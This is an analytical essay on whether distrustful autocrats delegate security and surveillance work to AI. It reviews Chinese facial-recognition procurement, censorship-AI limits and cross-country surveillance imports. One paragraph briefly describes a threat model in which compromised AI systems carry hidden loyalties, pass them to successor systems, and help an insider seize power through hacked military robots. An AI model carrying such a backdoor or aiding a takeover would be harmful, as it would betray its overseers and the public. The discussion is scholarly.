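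Punishment still works on the people who run the machine, but only if the ruler can catch them. Gunitsky and his co-author, the security expert Bruce Schneier, call these engineers "digital praetorians", after the guards who once sold the Roman throne. Their work is too technical for the ruler to judge, yet they decide which threats the system flags and how it presents them. When the mercenary leader Yevgeny Prigozhin sent his troops towards Moscow in 2023, Vladimir Putin depended on his security services to tell him what was happening. A future ruler may depend on software for such warnings, and an engineer who had made a deal with a challenger could delay the alerts by a few hours, which would look like a technical fault.

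Gunitsky cites Russia's response when IT specialists began to leave in 2022 as evidence that regimes already recognize this dependence. The government deferred their conscription, cut their firms' taxes and subsidized their mortgages, and it later exempted IT workers from mobilization. He argues that the government had to keep the whole profession because it couldn't know which few engineers it would need. The measures show that programmers had bargaining power, but they are weak evidence that Putin fears a coup by his engineers, because a country at war would want to keep its programmers anyway.

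The engineers' power over the ruler doesn't depend on how much authority the machine has. Niu (2026) uses the history of imperial China to describe "chancellorization", in which a sovereign keeps formal authority while real governing capacity moves to those who prepare his decisions. AI that only supports decisions can have this effect, because the ruler can't verify its output. A ruler who replaces a scheming intelligence chief with a dashboard therefore still depends on the people who maintain it.

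A disloyal AI developer could do more damage than a disloyal colonel. Davidson and colleagues point out that an entire AI workforce could derive from a few compromised systems, which could pass their hidden loyalty on to the next generation they design. An outsider could also hack military robots the state has already deployed. Controlling a fraction of the armed forces might be enough to seize power, because past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters could keep the other units from intervening.

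Many autocrats would also have to trust foreigners. Gunitsky notes that the American companies OpenAI and Oracle will operate the giant data centre that is central to the Emirates' AI plans. In June 2026 a US export-control order barred all foreign nationals from using the two most advanced models of Anthropic, another American company. Anthropic shut the models off for everyone until the government lifted the controls. Rulers have relied on foreigners for security before. Byzantine emperors employed the Varangian Guard, and in 2011 Abu Dhabi's crown prince paid an American contractor's company half a billion dollars for a foreign battalion to put down internal revolts. Foreign soldiers have few local allies to plot with, and the same may be true of foreign engineers. Unlike a foreign guard, however, AI run by a foreign company could stop working throughout the country as soon as another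 government ordered it shut off.

Horowitz also acknowledges that many autocrats protect themselves by keeping several armed organizations that can check one another, and that robotic forces under central command would undercut this. If the army, the presidential guard and the secret police all run on one system, whoever captures it controls all three. The ruler could give each its own system, much as Davidson and colleagues advise governments to buy critical AI from several independent providers. But he would then need more trusted staff, which gives up part of what he hoped to gain, and the systems would not be independent if they were all derived from the same model.

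Finally, somebody has to act on what the machines find. Lian (2026), in *Authoritarian AI's Last-Mile Problem*, stresses that surveillance alone does not enforce anything, and that a regime's henchmen can still shirk, defect or disobey. Software may identify everyone at a banned rally by evening, but officers have to go to their flats, take them away and guard them. A longer list of suspects could even make the ruler more dependent on his police. He can end that dependence only with machines that use force themselves, and those are the most dangerous systems to lose control of.

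### Watching officers instead of replacing them

A distrustful ruler can also keep his human enforcers and use AI to watch them, which only requires the AI to supply information. *Will AI Surveillance End Bureaucratic Autonomy?* (Nagawa 2026) argues that officials have been able to resist abuses of power because politicians can't fully observe what they think and do. AI can merge records once kept in separate systems, which lets leaders identify and punish disloyal officials on a large scale.

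But the people under surveillance may be powerful enough to stop it. China's Zero Trust system compared records from more than 150 government databases and flagged 8,700 officials for embezzlement and nepotism. Gunitsky recounts that local governments began to roll it back in 2019 under pressure from the officials it monitored, and he suspects that it worked too well for them to tolerate. Zero Trust looked for corruption in government offices, so it is only indirect evidence about soldiers and secret policemen, who would have better means of resisting.

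### How the predictions differ between personalist and party-based regimes

How fast each of these regimes delegates could depend on who can veto a deployment, how honestly subordinates report, what the leader loses on leaving office, and how much agencies and careers rely on human staff.

A personalist ruler can deploy a system over his generals' objections and cancel it overnight if it frightens him, so these regimes should adopt AI quickly but erratically. In a party-based regime, other leaders may be able to block a system that threatens them or insist on sharing control of it, as the previous section suggested. They might also accept it only for use against protesters and foreign enemies.

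Shared control could make a party regime more willing than a personalist one to delegate security work to AI. Davidson and colleagues propose that no single person should direct enough military AI to stage a coup. They have democracies in mind, but members of a party committee who fear one another also have reason to want such a rule. A personalist leader would see it as directed against him. Once a committee had agreed on safeguards, it could also use the party's branches to spread the AI system across the country.

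Personalist rulers, who decide alone, tend to get worse information from their subordinates, for the reasons Blattman and colleagues give in their discussion of the dictator's dilemma. This could speed up delegation, because such a ruler hears about successful demonstrations and seldom about failures. He may also want AI to supply the information his subordinates withhold, but AI may lack it too. An abstract in Marginal Revolution's *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?* (2023) describes an experiment with AI and data on Chinese censorship. Under repression people hide what they think, so the training data contain less useful information. The AI became less accurate at censorship as previous censorship and repression increased, the loss was larger in times of crisis, and more data didn't easily fix it. Henry Farrell and two co-authors argue more broadly in Foreign Affairs, as quoted in MediaPost's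 *the decline of western civilization optimized*, that AI can reinforce an autocracy's fantasies at the expense of understanding the world. A ruler who learned of these weaknesses would delegate less, but poor reporting from his subordinates makes it harder for him to learn of them.

Party regimes also hide failures, but officials with secure careers have less to fear from reporting them. Horowitz describes "adoption backsliding", in which early accidents turn a bureaucracy against a whole technology. This can happen only if officials hear about the accidents and can safely object, so backsliding should slow adoption more in party regimes than in personalist ones. The difference may shrink over time if, as Niu argues, AI makes failures less visible without making them less likely.

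A leader's prospects after leaving office affect how much risk he will take. In the previous section's survival calculation, a ruler with an even chance of keeping power, which a working system would raise to 0.8, would accept a risk of disaster, *q*, of up to 37.5 per cent. That calculation treated every way of losing power as equally bad. Suppose instead that an ordinary loss of office leaves him with a retirement worth 60 per cent as much to him as staying in power, while an AI disaster leaves him with nothing. He then delegates only if (1 − *q*)(0.8 + 0.2 × 0.6) is greater than 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6, so the limit falls to about 13 per cent. A personalist ruler who expects exile or prison however he loses power would therefore accept nearly three times as much risk as a party leader who can retire in comfort. This agrees with Horowitz's suggestion that fear of losing office makes autocrats more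 willing to accept dangerous uses of AI in nuclear forces.

The political replacement effect implies that high stakes could also make a personalist ruler warier of any system that weakens his hold on power. Other members of a ruling party can often expect to keep their positions under the next leader, so they have little reason to risk relying on unproven machines to save the present one. They would have more reason to take that risk if a mass uprising threatened to remove the whole party.

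Party bodies' strongest motive to block AI is that their members' careers depend on people doing the work. A ruling party rewards its members partly with posts in the police, the army and the administration. Automating those posts would leave it with fewer rewards to give, and its members would lose the influence they have because the leader needs their cooperation. They would therefore probably welcome systems that watch the public or help existing staff, and resist systems that replace staff. Work that the party already gives to outsiders is easier to automate. The Journal of Democracy's *How the CCP Outsources Surveillance* (2026) describes how the Chinese party has hired corporations to monitor public opinion and spot trouble early, which need not put any party official out of a job.

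Personalist rulers also reward supporters with military commands, and a cousin who loses his regiment to a machine may become a dangerous enemy. But the ruler can compensate the cousin with money or give him control of the machine. Replacing regiments led by men the ruler trusts less is even more attractive. His main difficulty is that he often relies on rival forces to check one another, which requires separate commanders with their own troops.

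On balance, a personalist ruler should be quicker than a party-based regime to let machines decide or act alone, especially in forces that answer directly to him, and quicker to reverse course after a scare. A party-based regime should make wider use of systems that inform and recommend, but hold back when machines would replace officials or escape the committee's control. Personalization should gradually weaken these restraints, even if the party's formal structure stays the same. The prediction for personalist regimes is less certain because it assumes the ruler can find people he trusts to run the system.

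### What would tell the two accounts apart

A ruler's actions after a coup attempt, a mutiny or a purge are more informative than purchases of surveillance equipment, which don't show who decides on an arrest.

| What to observe after the scare | If distrust speeds delegation | If distrust slows delegation |
|---|---|---|
| Vacant security posts | Machines take over the work and armed staff numbers fall | The ruler appoints new loyalists |
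| Authority of existing systems | Systems that used to recommend begin to decide or act alone | Systems may multiply, but they only inform or recommend |
| Rival security agencies | They come to share a system that the ruler's office controls | Each keeps its own staff and its own system |
| Response to a serious malfunction | Engineers repair the system and it keeps its authority | The ruler restores human approval |

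The explanations governments offer will be of little help. A party committee that wants to protect its members' jobs can say it is worried about accidents, and a ruler who fears his soldiers can say he is modernizing the army.

Foreign war complicates the comparison, because an army under attack may adopt autonomous weapons whether or not its ruler trusts it. Forces that work mainly at home, such as riot police and palace guards, are a better test. If a ruler survives a mutiny in his palace guard and replaces some of the guards with armed machines that need no officer's approval to fire, that would be strong evidence for Horowitz's argument. If he recruits new guards from his home region and installs cameras to watch them, he distrusts them but still prefers them to machines.

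## Local unrest and surveillance AI in China

The best evidence would be how rulers respond to coup attempts or mutinies, but these are rare and their aftermath is usually secret. Protests in China are common, and the government publishes many of its contracts, so researchers can see what local police buy after a protest. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) uses these records and finds evidence that unrest leads police to buy more facial recognition, and that this technology then reduces unrest.

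Beraja and colleagues took their record of unrest from the GDELT Project, which uses software to extract events from news reports around the world. They collected 9,267 events in China between 2014 and 2020 and assigned each to a prefecture, the administrative level between province and county. The events include protests, demands (such as for material aid or a change of policy) and threats (such as to boycott). Censorship could distort a record based on news reports, but they respond that Chinese censors have generally not targeted local unrest, and that counts based on Radio Free Asia, a broadcaster funded by the US government, show very similar levels.

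To measure purchases, the researchers used 2,997,105 contracts that all levels of the Chinese government issued between 2013 and 2019. To find those for facial recognition, they compiled a list of 7,837 Chinese firms that produce it, checked the list by hand, and kept the contracts these firms had won. They then sorted the contracts by buyer. Police departments, border and national security units, offices for "stability maintenance" and some "smart city" offices counted as public security, while banks, hospitals and schools did not. This left 28,023 public security contracts. In one, from August 2018, a city police department in the north-eastern province of Heilongjiang ordered a system that would cover at least 30 million people.

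This method identifies a purchase by its buyer and seller, not by what the seller delivered. The list of firms includes hardware makers such as Hikvision, so some of the contracts may have been for ordinary equipment.

### What police bought after unrest

Comparing restless prefectures with quiet ones would be misleading, because a big, rich city is likely to have both more protests and more money for equipment. Beraja and colleagues therefore estimated an equation of this form:

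purchases next quarter = β × unrest this quarter + prefecture effect + quarter effect + controls + error

The prefecture effect removes lasting differences between places, and the quarter effect removes nationwide changes. β measures whether a prefecture buys more than usual after it has had more unrest than usual. The controls account for local income, population and government revenue.

When unrest rose by one standard deviation, facial-recognition contracts rose by about 0.20 standard deviations in the next quarter. In the paper's summary statistics, one standard deviation is about 18.5 unrest events or 3.5 contracts, so 18.5 more events were followed by about 0.7 more contracts. The average prefecture signed 1.7 contracts a quarter. The conversion from standard deviations is rough, because the averages in those statistics imply about twice as many unrest events as the 9,267 the paper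 reports.

The timing suggests that the police were reacting to unrest. Their purchases were only slightly higher than usual before it, rose most in the quarter after it, and then fell back. But something else could have caused both the unrest and the purchases, such as a new local leader who provoked protests and liked new technology. Beraja and colleagues therefore used the weather to identify unrest that was partly due to chance. When protests are breaking out elsewhere in China, a thunderstorm may determine whether one also breaks out in a given area.

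They began with 18 weather measurements and combined them with one another and with an indicator of unrest elsewhere on the same day. They then used a statistical procedure called LASSO to pick the combinations that best predicted local unrest. The top predictor was thunder on days with unrest elsewhere. Finally, they estimated how purchases responded to the part of unrest that these combinations predicted. The effect was larger this time, between 0.35 and 0.38 standard deviations, or about 1.2 to 1.3 contracts.

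That larger estimate is less reliable than it looks, because the procedure divides the data at random. When Beraja and colleagues repeated it with 100 different random starting points, the median estimate was 0.24, close to the original 0.20. The method also assumes that weather affects police purchases only through unrest. A flood that damaged the local economy would break this assumption, but controlling for local income and revenue did not change the result, and weather by itself did not predict purchases.

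Police also bought more high-resolution cameras after unrest, about 5,500 more (0.43 standard deviations) for every 18.5 extra events. A year after buying AI, police departments were hiring fewer people, and a larger share of the recruits went to desk jobs instead of patrols. This is rare evidence that AI replaces people in security work. But it replaced patrol officers, not the commanders a ruler has most reason to fear, and departments needed the new desk staff to analyse what the AI produced.

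It is also unclear whether AI has made keeping order cheaper overall. In *China's AI-Empowered Censorship*, the Hong Kong democracy activist Law (2026) cites a Taiwanese research institute's estimate that China spent 1,331.7 billion yuan on "stability maintenance" in 2019, more than its official military budget of 1,189.9 billion.

### Whether the purchases reduced unrest

Police buy AI where there is already unrest, and unrest in one quarter of the year tends to continue into the next. A simple comparison could therefore make it look as if AI causes protests. Beraja and colleagues instead looked at weather that usually brings unrest, and asked if it has less effect where the police have already bought a lot of AI.

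In a prefecture with an average stock of AI, an increase of one standard deviation in such weather raised unrest by about 0.92 standard deviations, or about 17 events. With a stock one standard deviation above average, the rise was 0.69 standard deviations, or about 13 events, a quarter less. Where police had built up both AI and cameras, the effect was smaller by at least half. Cameras without AI made no difference.

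The reduction of a quarter is uncertain, as the standard error implies a 95 per cent confidence interval from almost no reduction to about half. Also, unlike the weather, the stock of AI was not a matter of chance, so the prefectures that bought more of it might have been better at preventing protests anyway. Beraja and colleagues checked for this and found that AI bought by hospitals, schools and other public bodies outside the security services had no significant effect. Places with more past unrest did not respond differently to the weather, and accounting for police hiring barely changed the result. These checks make other explanations less likely, but they can't rule out factors the data don't record, such as police who buy a lot of AI also paying more informants.

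A much larger data set gives similar results. *Limited Deterrence, Strong Preemption*, a paper for an August 2026 conference, combines data on 136,330 protests in China with data on facial-recognition purchases and on cameras that software found in 8.2 million street-view images. Cities with more facial-recognition capacity had fewer protests, especially where cameras were dense, but cameras alone had no reliable effect on a city's total number of protests. In the most heavily watched places, cameras suppressed protests within about 200 metres and may have pushed some of them a few hundred metres away.

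The paper's explanation is that a visible camera makes people careful near it, whereas facial recognition lets the authorities identify whom to stop before a protest can grow. The authorities still need people to make those stops. The city-level result is a correlation, and cities that buy more facial recognition might keep more of their protests out of the record.

Neither study shows that AI keeps the Chinese Communist Party in power. Beraja and colleagues say their findings don't mean that China's stability rests mainly on AI. The party also has a dense network of neighbourhood committees, local officials and community police stations. PRIO's *AI is neither the autocrat's silver bullet nor democracy's death sentence* argues that even in China, control of the digital world has not brought full control of what people do offline.

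*AI-tocracy* also bears on the political replacement effect, the reason some nineteenth-century rulers resisted railways. After a facial-recognition firm won its first public security contract in a prefecture with recent unrest, it produced about ten more software products over two years, an increase of 49 per cent, and many of these were for commercial customers. It also became three times as likely to start exporting. In terms of Acemoglu and Robinson's model, the ruler has no reason to block this technology, because it raises output and also strengthens him. Some of the exports go to other autocracies that have had unrest (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2025, *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI*).

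### Local police and the insecurity of the regime

The buyers in *AI-tocracy* are local police and other local offices. A police chief who orders facial recognition after a protest may be worried about his promotion or the next protest without believing that the party could fall. His purchase also carries little risk for the leaders in Beijing, because the government would survive if one prefecture's system failed or an insider took it over. The purchases are therefore weak evidence on whether fear of losing control makes rulers hold back from using AI for security work.

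The method also does not capture the effect of fear among national leaders. If they became afraid and told every prefecture to buy more AI, the quarter effect would absorb the whole increase, and β would not change. Such pressure exists. *China overhauls world’s biggest surveillance network with advanced AI* (Olcott, 2026) reports on a Financial Times analysis of more than a dozen procurement documents, which found that local governments were deploying new AI systems as Beijing pushed the police towards predicting unrest. A study of the regime's own insecurity would need to compare China at different times or with other countries.

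Every prefecture in the data belongs to the same party-based regime, so the results can't show whether a personalist ruler would buy more or less surveillance AI. They may not even apply to other party regimes. The Diplomat's *The Sentinel State* (2024) attributes the strength of Chinese surveillance to technology combined with the party's Leninist organization, and predicts that other governments that buy only the hardware will get less from it.

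The AI in these contracts also had little authority. Facial recognition matches a face to a name, and officers decide what to do next. Newer systems predict more but have not obviously gained more authority. China Media Project's *Chinese Surveillance Gets the AI Treatment* (2026) describes a system, patented by a Chinese academy, that uses sound, video and official reports to flag a "potential mass incident" as it begins to develop. The system then warns the police, so it is still at the lowest level of delegation.

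Local unrest is also a weak measure of danger to the regime, because most protesters want much less than a new government. Freedom House, an American group that monitors political rights, recorded 948 acts of dissent in China between July and September 2026. Workers led 44 per cent of them, homeowners 27 per cent and rural residents 9 per cent, according to *中國「異見」遍地開花！美NGO統計* (吳, 2026), on the Taiwanese news site Newtalk. More than half of the workers' protests were at construction sites, and unpaid wages were a prominent grievance. A builder demanding his wages is angry with a developer and may hope that the authorities will take his side. Some scholars argue that such protests can even help Beijing, because it learns from news of local unrest about problems that local officials would rather hide.

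The most serious threats may not appear in the counts. Officers planning a coup don't demonstrate beforehand, and popular anger can stay hidden until a small incident sets off a national uprising, as in East Germany in 1989 and Tunisia in 2010–11. A low count may therefore reflect public fear. The 948 events were a third fewer than in the same quarter of 2025, but Freedom House links the fall to tighter censorship, so people may not have been protesting less. If a worried regime censors more, the data could show less unrest just as its leaders become more afraid.

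### Censorship AI in a crisis

Facial recognition can identify people who are already protesting. A ruler who wants to act before a protest has to know what people are thinking, which is harder to learn when they are afraid to say it. Eddie Yang, the political scientist behind the censorship experiment in Marginal Revolution, called this the "Digital Dictator's Dilemma". He argued that AI becomes less accurate as repression increases, and that it loses the most accuracy in a crisis.

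Yang started with 10 million posts from Weibo, a Chinese social media platform similar to Twitter. The fullest account of the design is *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain’t what it’s cracked up to be*, by the political scientist Farrell (2023). According to Farrell, Yang scored the posts' political sensitivity with a model that a Chinese social media company uses. This let Yang approximate the tools that Chinese censors work with. Training the AI on many more censored posts barely improved its accuracy. Adding posts from Twitter, where Chinese speakers discussed similar subjects without censorship, improved it significantly.

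People under repression hide their views, so more data from the same platform mostly adds more cautious posts. This does little harm while everyone stays cautious, because the posts the AI judges resemble the ones it was trained on. In a crisis, people start to say what they think, often in words that were not in the training data.

In a crisis, the number of calls for protest that get past a filter can grow faster than the number posted. Suppose, using invented figures, that 1,000 posts call for protest on an ordinary day and the filter catches 90 per cent of them, so 100 get through. In a crisis there are 50,000 such posts, and the filter catches only 70 per cent because the wording is new, so 15,000 get through. That is 150 times as many posts reaching readers, from a 50-fold rise in calls for protest.

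People change what they do online in a crisis. Chang, Hobbs and colleagues (2022) found that the pandemic led more people to get around the censors, in *COVID-19 increased censorship circumvention and access to sensitive topics in China*. Later, protesters against China's strict COVID-19 rules held up blank sheets of paper, which contained no text for a filter to detect. Law cites these protests as an example of how slowly the government can react to a new form of dissent.

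An insecure ruler is affected in both ways. He has probably repressed more, which has spoiled his data, and he is more likely to face the kind of crisis in which the AI does worst. A secure ruler who has repressed less has a more accurate system but needs it less. In the earlier survival calculation, a ruler with an even chance of keeping power accepted up to a 37.5 per cent risk of an AI disaster, because a working system would raise his chances to 0.8. If he learned that the system would raise his chances only to 0.55 in a real crisis, he should accept no more than a 9 per cent risk. But he may not learn this in time, because tests in calm periods would make the system look better than it is.

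The problem is much smaller when censors already know what to look for. At a military parade in September 2025, a live broadcast picked up Xi and Putin talking about organ transplants and living to 150. Chinese platforms soon suppressed discussion of it, and Law describes a user whose joke about immortality, sent in a private WeChat message, never reached his colleague. The AI deletes such messages without human approval, though the only penalty is a lost message. Ambiguous posts still go to human reviewers. Law warns that the risk of overload grows during unrest, and that sensitive posts may spread more widely if the AI misses new slogans while the state cannot afford enough reviewers.

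Facial recognition should suffer less from this self-censorship, because people can hide their opinions more easily than their faces. This may be why Yang's results are bleaker for the regime than those in *AI-tocracy*. The two studies also looked at different conditions. Beraja and colleagues measured how AI affected ordinary fluctuations in local unrest, and a system that helps manage these could still be overwhelmed by a national uprising.

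Poor information may also hurt a ruler less than Yang's argument suggests, because his opponents are short of it too. In *Is there really a dictator's dilemma?*, Gehlbach, Luo and colleagues (2026) re-examine the old claim that repression makes an autocrat less secure by hiding discontent. In their formal model, heavy repression leaves the ruler's popularity unclear to both him and the opposition. People who privately want him gone may then stay at home because they don't know how many others agree.

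### Older results and newer AI

Both *AI-tocracy* and Yang's experiment are about older technology. The contract data in *AI-tocracy* end in 2019, and Farrell described Yang's experiment in July 2023, before most of today's language models existed. Yang presented the same findings in 2025 as *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control*, this time using the term "authoritarian data problem". Law wrote in March 2026 that the problem persists and that foreign data only partly solve it, because people write differently on Western platforms than on Chinese ones.

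Newer language models might reduce the problem, since developers train them on text from across the internet, including uncensored Chinese text. Training on such text was the remedy that worked best in Yang's experiment. Newer models may also be better at inferring the meaning of an unfamiliar pun or code word from context.

But state control can also affect what these models learn. UC San Diego's *Governments may shape what AI chatbots say by shaping the web* describes a 2026 study of how official media influence them, on which Yang is a joint first author. He and his colleagues further trained Llama 2 13B, an older Meta model whose training data had included little or no Chinese state media, on 6,400 news examples scripted by the Chinese state. Its answers were then more favourable to Beijing than the original model's nearly 80 per cent of the time, according to Fortune (2026). After 64,000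 examples, it described China as democratic, where the original had called it an autocracy.

That study tested a model's output on political topics, not its ability to detect dissent. A model that repeats the official line may still detect a post that contradicts it, so the result doesn't mean that newer AI is bad at censorship. The result matters more for a ruler who wants to use AI to find out what the public thinks. If he trains a model mainly on media he controls and then uses it to judge whether people are content, its answers may reflect that media's coverage instead of public opinion.

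## Comparisons across autocracies

Researchers have to compare countries to learn whether insecure autocrats outside China also buy more surveillance AI, and whether one-man regimes buy more than party regimes. They first need to know which countries have the technology.

### Which countries have the technology

*The Global Expansion of AI Surveillance* (Feldstein, 2019) presents the AI Global Surveillance Index, an early attempt to list the governments that use AI surveillance. Feldstein searched news reports, company documents and other public sources on 176 countries and found that at least 75 governments were using one or more of three tools: city-wide sensor and camera networks that vendors call "safe cities", facial recognition, and "smart policing", which uses data to predict crime and direct officers.

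AI surveillance tools were more common in advanced democracies, 51 per cent of which used them, than in electoral autocracies (41 per cent) or closed ones (37 per cent). Feldstein concluded that regime type was a poor predictor of adoption and that military spending was a better one. Forty of the fifty biggest military spenders used the tools, compared with 35 of the other 126 countries, or 28 per cent.

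The index records only whether a country has the technology, so a trial in one city counts as much as the surveillance network in Xinjiang. It also depends on what journalists and companies disclose. Turkmenistan, Belarus and Azerbaijan are missing because there was too little evidence on them. Yet Turkmenistan was one of the four states that relied most on digital repression in 2019, according to an essay by Frantz and Kendall-Taylor in Ogden and Hagen's *Digital Repression* (2023). Part of the democracies' lead may therefore come from their freer press.

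The update, Feldstein's *AI & Big Data Global Surveillance Index (2022 updated)*, raised the count to 97 of 179 countries. It also added a fourth tool, social media monitoring, so some of the increase may reflect the wider definition. Feldstein (2022) reports in *The Global Struggle over AI Surveillance* that democracies were still a majority of the users, 52 of the 97.

Regime type matters much more for what governments do with such tools. Frantz and Kendall-Taylor call it one of the strongest predictors of digital repression, which includes online censorship and internet shutdowns as well as surveillance. In both democracies and dictatorships, the tools in the index mostly inform officers or recommend where to send them, so comparisons based on the index don't cover the higher levels of delegation.

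### Imports in years of unrest

Beraja and colleagues started from Feldstein's sources in *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (revised April 2025). They confirmed 313 international deals among his 1,300 citations, then searched the websites and press coverage of the firms involved and of 2,878 surveillance companies from a financial database. This produced 1,636 deals between 2008 and 2021, some of them with private buyers. Their analysis covers the hundred largest economies, which they divide into mature democracies and a second group of autocracies and weak democracies.

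They report that autocracies and weak democracies are more likely to import surveillance AI relative to other advanced technologies, such as robots and genomic products. In absolute terms they import less of it, averaging 8.5 deals each, against 18.2 for mature democracies. After adjustment for income and distance, a given exporter was 3.8 percentage points less likely to sell one of the other technologies to an autocracy or weak democracy than to a mature democracy. For surveillance AI, the gap was about half a point. Surveillance AI is therefore a larger part of what these governments import, which fits Feldstein's finding that they are no more likely than democracies to have it.

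Relative to its sales of other technologies, China was about 22 percentage points more likely to export surveillance AI to an autocracy or weak democracy than to a mature democracy, while American exports showed no such difference.

When unrest in an autocracy or weak democracy was one standard deviation higher than usual for that country, its chance of importing Chinese surveillance AI that year rose by 7 to 10 percentage points. These countries averaged 2.2 Chinese deals over the 14 years, so the average chance in a given year was at most about 16 per cent, which makes this a large increase. This is the most direct evidence on insecurity, but the estimate is imprecise. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from just above zero to 19 points with the fullest set of controls, and it includes zero without controls.

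Several checks support the link. Imports didn't rise in the years before unrest. Mature democracies didn't import more from China when they had unrest, and autocracies didn't import more American surveillance AI or more of other advanced technologies. But imports of Chinese weapons followed a similar pattern, which suggests that governments were strengthening their security forces in general.

But annual data can't show whether the protests or the purchase came first within a year, and the measure of unrest is broad, covering twelve kinds of event that include investigations, sanctions and coercion. One of Beraja and colleagues' example headlines reports that police in Laos arrested eight activists who were planning a protest. A crackdown can therefore count as unrest, and a government may buy cameras as part of that crackdown whether or not it feels threatened by protests.

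The study's findings on elections fit this reading. Autocracies and weak democracies that imported more Chinese surveillance AI in years of high unrest also had larger declines in election quality. Beraja and colleagues suggest that the imports and the declines may be "joint outcomes" of a move towards tighter political control. They also found that only 1 of the 21 heaviest importers later became a consolidated democracy, compared with 5 of the other 23 countries. This contrast is weaker evidence than it looks, because if the six transitions had been distributed at random among the 44 countries, the heavy importers would have had one or none about 11 per cent of the time.

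All of this concerns mass uprisings, which have become a more common cause of dictatorships' collapse than coups. Frantz, Kendall-Taylor and Wright (2020), in *Digital Repression in Autocracies*, calculate that coups ended about a third of the regimes that collapsed between 1946 and 2000, and protests 16 per cent. Between 2001 and 2017 the figures were 9 per cent for coups and 23 per cent for protests. A ruler who bought cameras after 2008 was therefore preparing for the more likely threat. Nobody has yet used the trade data to test whether imports also rise after a failed coup or a purge. The published results also cannot separate party rule from one-man rule, because they group both with weak democracies.

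### Surveillance and the concentration of power

Martínez Pérez (2026), in *When Algorithms Replace Parties*, examines the internal politics of 65 authoritarian regimes in the Global South and East from 2000 to 2023, combining Feldstein's updated index with V-Party, a data set on political parties. Adoption of AI surveillance is associated with more personalized power, a smaller ruling coalition and fewer opposition seats in parliament. It is also associated with a more united ruling party that has stronger local branches. The full paper was available only to conference participants. The public abstract, from April 2026, gives the direction of each association but not its size or margin of error.

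Martínez Pérez argues that surveillance causes these changes. A dictator used to need a party to tell him who was disloyal, which gave its leading members bargaining power. Once machines supply that information, he needs those members less. They also know he may be watching them, so they hide their opinions and talk less to one another, which makes it harder for them to resist him together. He can then shrink the coalition. The party's local branches survive and grow stronger as a way of controlling territory.

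If this is right, AI could weaken a party's leadership while strengthening its lower levels. But the ruler would still face the dictator's dilemma, because he may learn little from the party's apparent unity about who would defend him in a crisis.

The study uses regime and year fixed effects, which work like the prefecture and quarter effects in *AI-tocracy*. Suppose, with invented scores, that regime A buys surveillance AI in 2016. Its average personalism rises from 0.50 in the four years before to 0.60 in the four years after. Regime B buys nothing, and its average rises from 0.30 to 0.34. The regime effects remove the constant difference between A and B, and the year effects remove the rise of 0.04 that both shared, leaving 0.06 as the estimated effect of adoption.

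A fixed-effects comparison would give the same answer if A's score had risen by a steady 0.025 a year since 2012, with no change when the cameras arrived. In that case, the leader was already taking over the state before buying the cameras. Fixed effects remove whatever is constant about a regime, but they don't remove a trend that was already under way.

At least three explanations could account for the association between personalist rule and adoption, and each implies a different pattern. Personalist rulers may adopt more because no committee can block the purchase, and because they tend to repress more anyway. Adoption may make regimes more personalist, as Martínez Pérez argues. Or a third factor, such as an uprising or an oil boom, may lead a ruler both to buy surveillance technology and to push his colleagues aside.

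| Explanation | What should happen first | A comparison that would test it |
|---|---|---|
| Personalist rulers adopt more | The leader takes control of appointments and the security services, then signs the contracts | When a personalist ruler dies of natural causes and a weaker successor follows, new purchases slow down |
| Adoption makes regimes more personalist | The coalition shrinks only once the system is running | It shrinks more where the leader's office receives the data than where the police ministry does |
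| Something else drives both | Purchases and purges both follow the same scare or windfall | Regimes that had the same scare but lost their supplier become just as personalist |

These comparisons require the date of each contract, the date the system started working, a yearly personalism score and a record of who receives the output. Existing data fall well short. Feldstein warned in 2019 that it was nearly impossible to say in which year a government was using a particular system, yet a fixed-effects study depends on knowing when adoption happened. The updated index also stops in March 2022, before the end of Martínez Pérez's study period.

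The third explanation has some support. Beraja and colleagues also found that purchases and institutional decline occurred together, in years of unrest. In *Targeting Loyalty*, Martínez Pérez applies the same design to welfare and finds that adoption is associated with less universal provision and more clientelism (giving benefits in return for political support). Surveillance might cause all of these changes by showing the ruler whom to reward, but a leader consolidating power by every available means would also produce them.

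It is also uncertain what kind of personalism the study measures. A September 2026 version of Martínez Pérez's abstract refers to "personalistic legitimation", meaning that a regime bases its right to rule on the leader himself. State television can glorify a leader who still has to bargain with his generals. The index that Geddes and her co-authors built measures who controls appointments and the security services, which matters more for who can order a machine into service. The September abstract no longer mentions stronger local branches, so that finding deserves less weight than the others.

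### Money, capacity and Chinese supply

Whether a government can afford AI surveillance may matter more than how insecure it is. The big military spenders in Feldstein's index tend to be rich and technically capable as well as worried about particular threats, so either their means or their fears could explain their high rate of adoption. In sub-Saharan Africa, where money and internet access were scarcer, fewer than a quarter of countries had the technology in 2019.

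Chinese companies have made surveillance technology easier to afford. In his essay for Ogden and Hagen, Feldstein writes that officials told him low prices were their most compelling reason to choose Chinese products. His 2019 report adds that soft loans were especially relevant in Kenya, Laos, Mongolia, Uganda and Uzbekistan, which might otherwise not have obtained the technology. CSIS (2019), a Washington think tank, found 73 agreements for Huawei's "Safe City" products in 52 countries, which tended to be middle-income, non-liberal and in Asia or Africa. Brookings' *Dealing with demand for China's global surveillance exports* finds that countries are more likely to adopt Chinese systems if they are strategically important to China or have high crime rates, so some governments may want cameras to deal with crime.

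Beraja and colleagues tested several of these alternatives. Countries that received more Chinese aid were not more likely to import its surveillance AI, and Chinese investment in infrastructure did not rise with unrest as surveillance imports did. Three of the 23 American companies in the data had announced limits on such sales, but China's tilt towards autocracies existed before the first announcement in 2018, though it was somewhat smaller. The estimated effect of unrest also remained after they controlled for national income, total trade and each country's trend.

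These tests make it unlikely that money or supply explains when countries buy. Money and supply matter more for which countries buy. When Beraja and colleagues compared 168 characteristics of importing countries, regime type made one of the largest differences to imports from China, but the size of the labour force and energy production also mattered. Trade data also exclude whatever a country builds for itself, so they leave out China, the most capable autocracy.

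Frantz and Kendall-Taylor find that richer dictatorships have more digital capacity but do not rely more on digital repression. Poorer ones can make up for a lack of skill with crude methods, such as shutting down the internet. They can also buy complete systems, which PRIO argues lowers the barrier to digital repression for governments that never built a network of human informants like China's.

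The surveillance systems that governments buy do not always work. Pakistan installed 8,000 cameras in Lahore in 2016, and crime in the surrounding province stayed flat or rose over the next several years. In the Philippines, people Feldstein interviewed described Chinese surveillance equipment largely as "security theater" that intimidated without making anyone safer. A frightened ruler might still pay for intimidation, so poor results don't show that he bought the equipment for reasons other than fear.

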